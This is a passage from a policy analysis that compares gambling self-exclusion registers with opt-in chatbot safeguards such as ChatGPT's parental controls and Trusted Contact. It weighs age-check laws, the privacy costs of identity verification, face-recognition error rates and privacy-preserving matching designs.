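An age check also establishes only whether someone is an adult, whereas a self-exclusion check has to establish whether this is the same person who asked to be refused. A 40-year-old who wanted to lock himself out of ChatGPT would pass every age check on a second account. If the age system works, a teenager's secret second account will have the compulsory teen protections, but not the parent's quiet hours or alerts, because nothing links it to the parent.

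### What the law requires of chatbots

Most of the chatbot laws and proposals concern age, and they differ in how much proof they demand.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing, humanlike conversation. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Because the law does not require operators to find out who is a minor, a company that never checks ages could have fewer duties than one that does.

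A second Californian law, Assembly Bill 1043, partly closes that gap from 1 January 2027. Operating system makers must ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, and pass an age range to apps that request it. An app developer that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. Nobody has to show a document, so the age range can be wrong if someone enters a false age or date of birth. The system will work best when a parent sets up the child's phone.

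Under Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companies whose companion chatbots can produce sexual or self-harm material must check that users are adults before giving them access to it. Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks on services that publish pornography, including AI-generated pornography. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and ban AI companions for minors.

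These measures require companies to distinguish adults from minors, but not to recognise an adult who has asked for a limit or to apply a family's restrictions to a teenager's other accounts. A chatbot company could comply with all of them and still let someone avoid an opt-in safeguard by signing up with a new email address.

### What identity closes and what it leaves open

To close that gap, a company would have to link each account to a person, as Sweden does with gambling. OpenAI could then apply quiet hours to every account the teenager held, and an adult could set a limit that opening a second account would not undo. OpenAI would have to verify everyone, because people evading a limit would otherwise use unverified accounts. This would demand a lot of hundreds of millions of people, and reduce their privacy, in order to restrain the few who have asked for it.

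Even then, the limit would apply only to the company's services. Extending it to other companies would require a shared register, which still would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

People could also still use someone else's verified account, and these may be easier to borrow for chatbots than for gambling. A man who bets through his wife's account risks money in her name, and the transactions may show on her bank statement. A teenager who uses a parent's ChatGPT account on the family computer leaves only a conversation, which the teenager can delete.

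## What identity checks cost in privacy

A supplier has to check everyone in order to refuse the few people who have self-excluded. Betting companies had sent BetStop 21.9 billion queries by the end of 2024, according to Eccles, but fewer than 54,000 people had joined the register even by December 2025.

Face recognition has the same imbalance. South Australia requires it in venues authorised to run 30 or more machines, if at least one takes banknotes, according to the state regulator, Consumer and Business Services. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that more than 50 million scans there produced just over 1,700 possible matches, or about one in 29,000. People who join a self-exclusion scheme ask to be recognised, but the scans also cover other customers. In Context's *Australia bets on facial recognition for problem gamblers*, the campaign group Digital Rights Watch objects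 that people who never joined a scheme should be able to visit a pub without a face scan.

### Lists of people who wanted to stop

Most people on a self-exclusion list have a gambling problem, so a leak can hurt them more than a leak of ordinary customer records would. *NZ* (Dissent, 2016), a post on DataBreaches.net, describes how a passer-by found 33 pages of one such list in a public rubbish bin in Hamilton, New Zealand. The pages contained the names and photographs of 56 people who had asked the New Zealand Racing Board not to take their bets, including well-known local businesspeople and a sports personality. Some had signed up more than four years earlier. A scheme that relies on staff to recognise faces puts a copy of the list, with photographs, in every shop.

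An intruder viewed personal information in Tasmania's database of people excluded from gambling venues. Counsellors, venues and the regulator all use the database. The Tasmanian Department of Treasury and Finance's *Tasmanian Gambling Exclusion Database Breach* dates the intrusion to the weekend of 28 and 29 March 2025, but those dates fell on a weekend in 2026, so the year may be a mistake. Officials found no evidence that anyone had downloaded the data, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Hackers access personal information in Tasmanian Government data breach*. The intruder could still have written down names. The department warned that scammers might pose as officials, venues or gambling counsellors, which could make victims wary of genuine offers of help.

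Tasmania also plans to use the scheme for face recognition. The government said the technology would be mandatory and would use the scheme's images of all excluded patrons (Premier of Tasmania, 2026). A leak of these images would be harder to remedy than a leaked password, because people can't change their faces.

The Philippine case shows the risk of giving many companies access to an exclusion list. Hackers obtained a list of people barred from the country's casinos and described it online as a list of gambling addicts. Reyes's *Names on hacked Pagcor list not gambling addicts* reports that Pagcor, the state gambling regulator, said the list had probably come from one of its licensees. Most of the 560,000 names belonged to government officials, whom the law bars from gambling. Only 1,711 people were listed at their own request or a casino's. Mixing the two groups made it somewhat harder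 to tell who those 1,711 people were, but it also exposed hundreds of thousands of officials to a false accusation.

### Documents that outlast the check

Age checks can leave a company with copies of passports and driving licences. Discord, a messaging platform, used a contractor called 5CA for customer support, including users' appeals against decisions about their age. In autumn 2025 an intruder broke into the contractor's systems and demanded a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their identity documents exposed. The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

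The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. They were demanding a ransom and had a reason to exaggerate, so Discord's figure of 70,000 users is more credible, but that is still a lot of documents for one contractor to lose.

Most Discord users had never sent a document. Those who had were disputing a decision about their age, so the adults among them took this risk only because Discord had doubted they were adults. ChatGPT's age prediction has the same weakness, because adults it misclassifies have to verify their age. Discord has since announced a similar arrangement. According to *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Discord expects to infer most adults' ages from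 their activity. The rest must scan their face or upload a document to avoid the restrictions for teenagers.

Inferring age reduces the number of documents a company collects, but not the risk to each person who still has to provide one. Companies can reduce that risk by recording only the result of a check and deleting the image of the document immediately. Immediate deletion is harder for appeals, because the reviewer needs the document until the case is closed.

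Gambling companies can leak more than identity documents. Teiss' *German gambling giant Merkur exposed the data of over 1 million customers* describes a misconfigured system that left players' names, gaming histories and transactions open to outsiders until a security researcher found it. Records like these can reveal a gambling problem even in someone who never self-excluded.

### New uses for protective data

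A company has to keep some details about an excluded customer to recognise her if she comes back, and someone can then misuse them, for example by sending her marketing. The Australian bookmaker Sportsbet meant to text a survey link to 747 customers and accidentally included 154 people who had self-excluded or were taking a break from betting. It stopped the same day, before another 48,891 messages went out, and the regulator fined it A$92,500, according to The Straight's *Sportsbet fined $92,500 for marketing to excluded customers*.

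Marketing partners create another privacy risk. In October 2022 a man complained to the Northern Territory Racing Commission that an affiliate of the bookmaker Betr, and then a Betr manager, had invited him to open an account. A year earlier he had asked for a permanent ban from every bookmaker in the territory, including any licensed later. An affiliate can avoid inviting excluded people only if someone checks its contacts against the exclusion list, but that check gives another business a way to find out who is on it.

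Knowing that a ban has ended is useful to marketers. Eccles describes a company that legally emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended. He recommends that companies send marketing only to former registrants who ask for it, and that they keep the betting history of people who return so that staff can spot signs of renewed harm. To follow either recommendation, a company would have to keep a record that someone had self-excluded, possibly for years after the ban ended.

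Eccles also suggests considering whether ACMA should be able to share data with police and emergency services when someone's health or safety is in danger. That power could save lives. But people who join a register to stop betting may not expect police to get their data, and some might not join if they knew it could happen.

### Character.AI's chats

A betting record contains stakes and dates, but people may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 shows that such conversations can outlast the company that collected them.

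Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the planned sale included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Safety monitoring tends to produce records like these scores. A company must label a conversation as worrying before it can alert a parent or trusted contact, and a later owner could acquire that label along with the chat.

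Under the first agreement, the buyer would have paid $10 million and faced no contractual limits on how it used or passed on the data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale depended on a court order to move the chats without further consent from users, and that the promises about users' privacy would end once the sale closed. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors.

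The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that state law bars the sale of chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors. Maryland's attorney general said children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

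The terms announced after the auction were better for children. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the same bidder won the platform for more than $32 million, and no under-18s' accounts or associated data will transfer. Other users' chats will transfer with the platform so that those users can keep using their accounts. Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. The court still has to approve the deal, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

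The exception for minors may not cover some of the people the attorneys general wanted to protect. A user who wrote to a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18 no longer has an under-18 account, so those early chats could transfer. The chats of a teenager who registered as an adult, and whom the company never identified as a minor, could transfer too. Verified identities would have increased the risk for everyone whose data does transfer, because a new owner could have received their legal names along with their conversations.

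### When the check picks the wrong person

Suppose 10,000 people visit venues that use face recognition, and 10 of them are enrolled in self-exclusion. The system recognises 95 per cent of enrolled visitors and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Wrong alerts: 9,990 × 0.001 = 10.0

When one visitor in 1,000 is enrolled, about half of an identity check's alerts point to the wrong person, even if the check wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other visitors. If only one visitor in 10,000 were enrolled, there would be about ten wrong alerts for each correct one.

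A longer list makes mistakes more common, because the system compares each visitor with everyone on it. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a visitor who isn't on the list has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly matched when it holds 1,000 people, and about a 1 per cent chance when it holds 10,000. Higher uptake would prevent more gambling harm, but staff would also stop more people who aren't on the list.

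South Australia's figures suggest that real systems can produce far fewer false matches than in this example. About 50 million scans led to just over 1,700 reported possible matches, whereas a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced about 50,000 wrong alerts. Even if every reported match was wrong, the rate would be only about 0.003 per cent. The true rate could be higher if the total leaves out alerts that staff had already dismissed.

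An average false-match rate can also hide large differences between groups. If a tenth of visitors belonged to a group with a rate of 0.5 per cent, and the rate for everyone else was 0.1 per cent, that group would account for about 36 per cent of wrong alerts. The Alliance for Gambling Reform wants regulators to approve a system only after independent tests show that it works well for people of colour, women, older people and people with disabilities.

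New South Wales' draft code for venues requires a person to confirm each match, according to Biometric Update. If staff in the example dismissed nine in ten wrong alerts and one in ten correct ones, they would make about 8.6 correct stops and one wrong one. For visitors, the drop in wrong stops outweighs the missed matches, provided that staff look carefully and the venue does not encourage them to ignore excluded customers.

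Staff can identify someone correctly and still be wrong about what that person's exclusion covers. In *Gaming News* (2026), the Tasmanian Department of Treasury and Finance reminded venues to read exclusion orders carefully, because several reported breaches were not breaches. The people involved had excluded themselves only from gambling and could still enter the venue.

Errors can also occur at enrolment. Eccles reports that people have registered others on BetStop without their consent, and that such cases can take a lot of time to investigate. Even a perfectly accurate identity check would then block someone who never asked for a ban.

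### People without documents, and people who say less

To join BetStop, a person needs a Medicare card, an Australian driving licence or an Australian passport. According to Eccles, more than half of registrations take under five minutes and about 95 per cent of users register online without help. Those figures leave out anyone who couldn't register because they had no suitable document. Bookmakers can also accept bank records, so an overseas student with an Australian bank account but none of the three documents might be able to open a betting account but not join the register.

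If a chatbot required identity documents, people without them could lose access to it. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from an American think tank that opposes checking every user's age, notes that not every adult has government identification. Face scans avoid that problem, but they are poor at distinguishing 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds.

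People who have to give their legal name may also tell a chatbot less. ITIF cites a finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice, and it lists stigma among the barriers to ordinary care. Someone who turns to a chatbot because of that stigma may be put off by having to identify themselves first. In the BetStop survey, privacy was the most common reason for not naming a support person, even though users could choose that person themselves. This evidence is indirect, and some people may find it easier to confide in a company than in a relative.

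Even if identity checks deterred only a few people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, the harm could outweigh the benefit of stricter enforcement. Suppose 1,000 people would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Of these, 100 have named a trusted contact, and 10 of the 100 would use a second account to avoid an alert. Linking every account to a verified person could restore the safeguard for at most those 10. If the identity check made 2 per cent of the 1,000 keep quiet, 20 people would lose whatever help the conversation might have brought. Whether the check does more good than harm depends on how much an alert helps compared with a conversation, which is uncertain.

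### Designs that reveal less

How much privacy people lose depends partly on who holds the list and who sees the checks. Sending BetStop's list to every betting company, which Eccles rejected, would have kept the register's operator from seeing which customers the companies were checking. But every company would then have held the data, and the companies vary greatly in size and technical skill. The number of companies has grown from about 130 to nearly 200 since the register was set up. If each of 200 companies had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

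When a company queries a central register, it learns only whether the people it asks about are enrolled. But the register's operator receives the details of everyone the companies check, including people who never self-excluded. If the operator kept the queries, it could work out which companies each person uses and how often they log in. A central register therefore protects its members better than a distributed list, but it requires everyone else to trust the operator to delete what it receives.

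**Hashed identifiers.** A hash function turns a detail such as a phone number into a string of characters that nobody can convert back directly. A register could send out hashes instead of names, and each company could hash its own customers' details and look for matches. However, someone with the list could identify people by hashing every possible phone number and comparing the results. Australian mobile numbers start with 04 and have eight more digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and a computer that tested 10 million a second would get through them in ten seconds. With a deliberately slow hash that took a tenth of a second per guess, testing them all would take 116 days on one processor but less than three hours on 1,000. Adding a secret key would stop outsiders from guessing, but companies would need the key to compare their customers, so they could still guess. Hashing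 also makes approximate matching much harder, because "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" produce unrelated strings.

**Private set intersection** lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose a company and a register both convert the same person's details into the number 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. The company's secret power is 5 and the register's is 7.

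1. The company calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, and sends the 13 to the register.
2. The register raises 13 to the power of 7, which leaves 9, and returns the 9.
3. The register also sends its own list in disguised form. This person's entry is 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2.
4. The company raises 2 to the power of 5, which gives 32 and leaves 9. The two results match, so the customer is on the list.

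Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret powers. The company learns which of its customers are enrolled, while the people running the register learn only how many customers the company checked. They still have to limit the number of checks, because a company could otherwise check people who are not its customers. Google's Chrome browser uses a related method to warn people about leaked passwords. BetStop does not work this way, and switching would be difficult because it has to match imperfect records.

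In the early 2010s, Ontario's lottery corporation introduced a face-recognition system in its casinos to identify self-excluded gamblers, which it developed with the province's privacy commissioner and the University of Toronto. The cameras have to scan every visitor, but the system encrypts each self-excluded person's record with a key tied to their face, so only a sufficiently similar face unlocks it. A thief who copied the database could not simply read the names, though with a good photograph of a particular person, the thief might be able to test whether that person was enrolled.

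An anonymous credential can let a service block a person without learning her name. A trusted body checks a woman's identity once and puts a secret number on her phone. When she opens a chatbot account, the phone combines that number with the name of the service to produce a code. The code is always the same at that service, so the company can tell that a second account belongs to the same person, but it does not reveal her name and is different at every other service. If she asks for a month's lockout, the company blocks the code. Researchers have also designed versions in which a service can block someone without being able to link that person's separate visits.

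An anonymous credential, stored on a user's phone and producing the same code for all of her accounts, would stop her from avoiding safeguards by opening a second account, without telling the chatbot company who she is. But every user would need a credential, so people without documents could still lose access. A user who had opted in to safeguards could also get around them by borrowing someone else's phone, or by reporting her own lost and getting a replacement credential, unless the issuer made sure that the replacement produced the same codes.

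| Design | What the supplier learns | What the register or issuer learns | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| List shared with every supplier | Everyone who is enrolled | Nothing about who uses which supplier | British betting shops, Philippine casinos |
| Central queries | Which of the people it asks about are enrolled | Details of every customer it receives a query about | BetStop, Gamstop |
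| Hashed list | Everyone who is enrolled, if it is willing to guess | Nothing about who uses which supplier | No known national gambling register |
| Private set intersection | Which of its customers are enrolled | How many customers the supplier checked | Password checks, but no known gambling register |
| Encrypted face templates | Which visitors match | No names until a face unlocks a record | Ontario casinos |
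| Blockable credentials | That a code is blocked, but not whose it is | Who has a credential, but not where they use it | Research designs, but no known gambling or chatbot scheme |

### Whether the intrusion is proportionate

An identity check is proportionate if the harm it prevents justifies the intrusion and no milder measure would work nearly as well. Checks for online gambling meet this standard fairly easily. Bookmakers already have to verify their customers' identities under anti-money-laundering law, and a query to the BetStop register mostly reuses the details they collect, so the extra loss of privacy is small as long as the register is secure.

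Most chatbot companies have no identity records to reuse. Requiring them to verify every user would create those records and link them to conversations that are often more revealing than a list of bets. The benefit would also be limited, because users could still avoid a restriction by switching to a service that did not check identity. Identity checks are therefore harder to justify for chatbots than for bookmakers.

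For children, ITIF proposes a less intrusive alternative, in which parents can turn on a child flag when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the content if they found it. Nobody would have to send a document, and adults would not have to do anything on their own devices. But the flag is opt-in, and the gambling evidence suggests that many parents would not turn it on.

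Adults who set their own limits may not need identity checks either. In the earlier betting example, a nuisance worth 2 was enough to stop the man on a usual evening. A chatbot company could create a similar nuisance by making users wait a day for any change to their limit and applying the limit to every account with the same phone number, device or payment card. Companies often have those details already. A user could still get round the limit by opening a new account on another device, which would not be hard enough to stop some people. Before asking hundreds of millions of others to prove who they are, a government or company should have evidence that many people evade their limits this way, come to serious harm, and would not simply move to another chatbot.

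## Whether the gambling evidence applies to AI

The gambling research suggests a prediction about tools such as ChatGPT's parental controls and Trusted Contact. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An opt-in AI safeguard protects only the people for whom someone has switched it on.
2. Most people at risk will not have it switched on.
3. Those who do can move, at little cost, to a supplier that the safeguard does not bind.
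4. The safeguard therefore prevents only a small share of all harm, unless it covers more suppliers or applies by default.

Low uptake is enough to support the conclusion, because even a perfect safeguard can prevent at most the enrolled group's share of the harm. The benefit shrinks further if enrolled users switch to another supplier's chatbot. Evidence that people rarely switch would soften the prediction, but only evidence of high uptake could overturn it.

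### What a chatbot can do for people who never enrol

The first claim is nearly true by definition. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a journalist asked ChatGPT about a user in serious danger who had not set up Trusted Contact, and ChatGPT replied that it could not notify anyone.

ChatGPT can still respond to messages from a user who has not opted in. It can give a hotline number, urge the person to call a friend, and refuse to explain methods of suicide. A gambling register has no information about people who have not joined. A bookmaker sees every customer's bets, but a rising stake is ambiguous, whereas someone may tell a chatbot outright that they want to die. This is a good reason to expect more from AI safeguards in general than from self-exclusion, but not from the opt-in ones, because the protections that reach everyone do not depend on opting in.

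Detection could also prompt people to opt in. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest setting up Trusted Contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. A gambling register cannot invite people to sign up at such a moment. However, the feature starts working only when the contact accepts, which can take up to a week. It may therefore not help in the crisis that prompted the suggestion, though it may help in a later one. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the set-up simple when she tried it, but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset.

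### How many people at risk will have the safeguard on

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact has seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The journalist, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account did not get one either, and when she asked ChatGPT about the feature, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. This is a small sample, but it makes high uptake among ordinary users hard to believe.

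Uptake among people at risk could be higher. In focus groups held by Whiteside and her colleagues, people who attend peer support for suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they had already told someone about those thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never confided in anyone to be more reluctant, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. The Australian who decided not to name his wife on BetStop gave a milder version of this reason, that she had enough to worry about. If Lockman is right, Trusted Contact will mostly enrol people who already have somebody to turn to.

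Parental controls do not depend on the child taking the first step, but it is unclear how many parents will take it:

- By the end of 2022, fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report cited by Social Media Today.
- Greenfield (2025) reports a survey in which 47 per cent of parents said they made full use of the parental controls available to them.
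- In a survey of 1,007 Australian parents, commissioned by Snapchat and reported by Narooma News, 82 per cent knew of such controls but 57 per cent were not using them on apps and online platforms.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys covered controls in general, while the Instagram figure is for one service. If 44 per cent of families use controls, but each sets them on only a quarter of the services its child uses, about 11 per cent of the teenagers on a typical service would have them. Parents may also overstate how careful they are. In the Australian survey, 66 per cent had used controls at some time and 43 per cent were using them when surveyed. Perhaps a third of those who tried them had stopped, although the two questions may have covered different tools.

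None of the three sources has separate data on teenagers at risk. Worried parents may be quicker to link accounts, or the most troubled teenagers may live in the families least able to do so. Some families also rely on other methods. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) found that household rules were more common than technical controls for every type of device. It is therefore very plausible that most people at risk will go without Trusted Contact, but somewhat less certain that most will go without parental controls.

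### Whether people would switch to another chatbot

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, argues that a company that acts alone to make its companion chatbot safer will lose users to competitors. The brief gives no figures on switching, and some evidence suggests that people grow attached to one particular chatbot. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotional and when Replika, a companion app, tried to reduce users' dependence on it. In both cases users protested, and some reported a sense of loss. OpenAI then brought back many of the features.

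A companion that remembers two years of conversations is harder to replace than a slot machine. People who feel that way may stay with the service, so a safeguard there would continue to cover them. The protests are weak evidence of this because they show that people minded the change, but not whether they left. Attachment could also make people less willing to accept a limit, or quicker to remove one.

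Trusted Contact gives people less reason to switch to another chatbot than a ban or quiet hours would, because they need one only for conversations they want to hide.

Many young people are outside the reach of a ChatGPT safeguard without having switched from ChatGPT to another chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites a 2026 survey in which 67 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots and 40 per cent mentioned ChatGPT. That leaves 27 per cent, or two in five of those who had used chatbots, who did not mention it. Some of them may have used ChatGPT anyway, but its parental settings cannot protect those who only use other chatbots.

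### Why chatbots are harder to exclude people from

A national gambling register depends on licences. A company needs no comparable licence to offer a chatbot in Britain, Australia or the United States, so a chatbot register would have no fixed list of suppliers to check it.

According to Fraser and colleagues, Australia's online safety code applies both to chatbot companies and to sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must enforce terms that require their customers to obey Australian law, and companies that break the code can face penalties of up to A$49.9 million. The same approach could extend an exclusion to some smaller suppliers. It could not cover models that people have already downloaded, and the present code deals with harmful material, not people's requests to be refused.

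Gambling also involves payments, which a bank can block and a family can notice. Many chatbots are free, so a person can switch to another one without making a payment. This makes switching easier to hide from family and harder for researchers to measure.

Another problem is that chatbots have everyday uses. In a survey of American teenagers by Pew Research Center (2026), 57 per cent had used chatbots to look for information, 54 per cent for schoolwork and 47 per cent for fun. A parent who blocked them completely would take away a homework tool along with the late-night conversations. Most families will therefore prefer a partial limit, which leaves the teenager with a working account and a good excuse for using it.

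### A calculation for Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact needs one more factor than the gambling formula, because an alert does nothing until the contact acts on it:

protective value = has an active contact × writes about the crisis in ChatGPT × alert goes out × contact acts in time × harm prevented that would otherwise have happened

Each factor is a share of the people who passed the previous step. OpenAI has published none of these shares, so the values below are invented to show how the calculation works and are not a forecast.

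| Step | Low example | High example | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an active contact | 2% | 20% | About 10% of BetStop users name a support person |
| Writes about the crisis in ChatGPT | 50% | 80% | The feature does not work in voice mode |
| Alert goes out | 30% | 80% | People review each case, aiming to finish in under an hour |
| Contact acts in time | 50% | 80% | Nothing published |
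| Harm prevented that would otherwise have happened | 20% | 50% | Nothing published |
| Protective value | 0.03% | 5.1% | |

Both examples start with 100,000 adult ChatGPT users who will go through a suicidal crisis and would all suffer the same amount of harm without the safeguard. In the low example, 2,000 have an active contact, 1,000 of those write about the crisis, 300 alerts go out, and 150 contacts act in time. Those contacts prevent as much harm as 30 of the users would have suffered. In the high example, the harm prevented equals what 5,120 users would have suffered. That is about 170 times the low result, although no single factor differs by more than ten times between the examples.

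The result also depends heavily on the steps after enrolment. If all 100,000 had a contact, the low example would still give only 1.5 per cent, while the high one would give about 26 per cent. Enrolling more people achieves little if the alerts do not go out or the contacts do not know what to do.

Outsiders have come closest to measuring the third step, but only for the parental version. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) takes its headline figure from the Common Sense Media tests, which OpenAI disputes. The figure is not a detection rate, because one conversation can contain dozens of prompts and need only one alert, and some of the prompts may not have called for any.

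Human review could become a bottleneck if many more people enrolled. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm. Fraser and colleagues give the underlying figure as 0.15 per cent of interactions, but they multiply it by 800 million users, which makes sense only if it is a share of users. ChatGPT now has a billion weekly users, and the same share of them would be 1.5 million people. If all of them had a contact and one in ten needed a ten-minute review, the reviews would take 25,000 hours a week. That would require 625 full-time reviewers, compared with the "small team" that OpenAI describes.

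The formula leaves out two effects. Before any alert goes out, ChatGPT encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests how to begin. Some users may do so, and the feature then helps without an alert. But an alert can make things worse if the contact responds with anger or calls the police unnecessarily, and a user who fears this may stop confiding in anyone. The selection that Lockman expects could raise or lower the benefit of an alert, because people with a close friend to name are more likely to get a good response but also more likely to have found help without the alert.

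### What governments could ask of companies

Three approaches to policy differ mainly in who has to act before a user gets any protection.

ITIF wants better optional tools, chiefly parental controls that are easy to find and cover time limits, privacy and content. It argues that families and children differ, so a feature that harms one child may help another, and that a ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour. It opposes time limits set by law, partly because children can get round them with a second account or a friend's. The same objection applies to the limits it wants parents to set, although a child who has agreed to a limit at home may try less hard to avoid it. ITIF also supports laws that make chatbots refer suicidal children to crisis services. Its proposed child flag would work across every app on a device, which would considerably improve coverage for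 families that switched it on.

Bernstein would require companies to show, before launch, that a companion chatbot has working guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Regulators could recall products already on the market until their makers had redesigned them. Bernstein argues that the proposals people call bans are recalls of this kind, limited to children and to chatbots that simulate companionship. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, but companies take more care because a regulator could order one. Bernstein opposes letting children use these chatbots with parental consent, arguing that children routinely get round parental controls and companies have little incentive to enforce them.

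A recall avoids the main weakness of opt-in tools, their dependence on enrolment. But it would not end displacement. If users leave safer products for less safe ones, as Bernstein believes, some would also leave a recalled product for one the regulator had missed. A recall would also take companions away from people who had come to rely on them, which is why Fraser and colleagues think restrictions should come in gradually and with notice. Showing that a product does not displace friendships could take years, and the children it might have helped would go without it in the meantime.

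Default protections, such as those in ChatGPT for Teens, fall between these two positions. The product stays available, but everyone the company recognises as a teenager gets a safer version. Companies do not always choose such defaults freely. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve chatbots. Critics doubt that a company's own defaults are enough. The child-safety experts in Bonifacic's (2026) *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* say that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted.

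Trusted Contact can't be on by default, because the user has to choose the contact. OpenAI could still ask every adult who opens an account to name someone or decline. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the ideal would be to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Asking at sign-up would take users a few seconds and require no identity check. It would probably increase uptake more than a page in the settings menu, though many people would skip the question.

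Fraser and colleagues say age limits and content filters, which they call "locks and blocks", are necessary but too narrow, because harm can build up over months of conversation in which no single message breaks a rule. They propose a general duty of care. A company under such a duty could not answer a complaint simply by pointing to a tool the user had not turned on.

### Whether optional tools shift the responsibility

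Critics of opt-in safeguards most fear that a company will point to an unused tool when a teenager comes to harm. If the parents never linked their accounts, the company can present the harm as the family's failure, and it has less reason to change the product. British charity-style campaigners and others share this concern. *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), by Parent Zone, an organisation that advises families on digital life, provides the most detailed evidence for it.

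Parent Zone's researcher set up accounts on 13 services, including ChatGPT, and counted 966 tools for users and parents. Finding and activating them all took three and a half hours, or about 13 seconds each, which leaves no time to decide whether each one is a good idea. The social network X also asks for a parent's identity document and the child's birth certificate, and warns that approval can take 60 days. Parent Zone concludes that so much complexity can place "unreasonable burdens on the user". It partly blames an earlier British government's decision to drop planned rules on legal but harmful content and offer these tools instead.

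The total overstates the work a family faces, because Parent Zone counted every option within a bundle as a separate tool and no parent needs all 966. The same task took seven hours in 2023, so the tools have become quicker to use. But time isn't the only burden. In a poll that Parent Zone cites, around a third of parents said that setting limits online leads to conflict with their child.

The main reply to the criticism is that optional tools often help the people who use them. In the Australian survey, 92 per cent of parents who had used parental controls said the controls helped. Snapchat paid for the survey and has an interest in that answer, but most BetStop users who named a support person also found doing so helpful. Removing optional tools because most people ignore them would hurt the people who use them. Many parents also want a role. FOSI found that 91 per cent consider parents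 responsible for teaching children about online safety, while only 27 per cent think technology companies protect children effectively from harmful content.

Both sides can be right, since a tool can help its users and still give the company an excuse. The main question is whether the company also has duties of its own. Once a gambler joins Gamstop, the bookmaker must refuse the bet, but most AI safeguards place no similar duty on the company. Within a year of introducing parental controls, OpenAI had made some of the protections automatic, which counts against the harshest version of the criticism.

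### The figures that would settle it

Companies already publish some numbers, but not those needed to test the prediction. OpenAI has said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average over all teenagers is little evidence about those in danger, and fewer than 2 per cent could still mean almost 20,000 in every million. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, as ITIF notes, but like the number of names on a gambling register, this is a count without a denominator.

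A better opportunity is coming. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI will publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with the second half of 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work but has not named any measures. To test the argument, it and its competitors would need to publish:

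- how many accounts they flagged for a serious risk of self-harm, and what share of those had an active trusted contact or linked parent at the time
- how many flags led to an alert, how long the alert took to arrive, and how many serious conversations an independent audit found that the system had missed
- how many contacts opened the alert, and what they say they did next
- how many people removed a contact or unlinked a parent, and how soon before or after an alert
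- how much enrolled people used other chatbots, from surveys or from volunteers who agree to share their records

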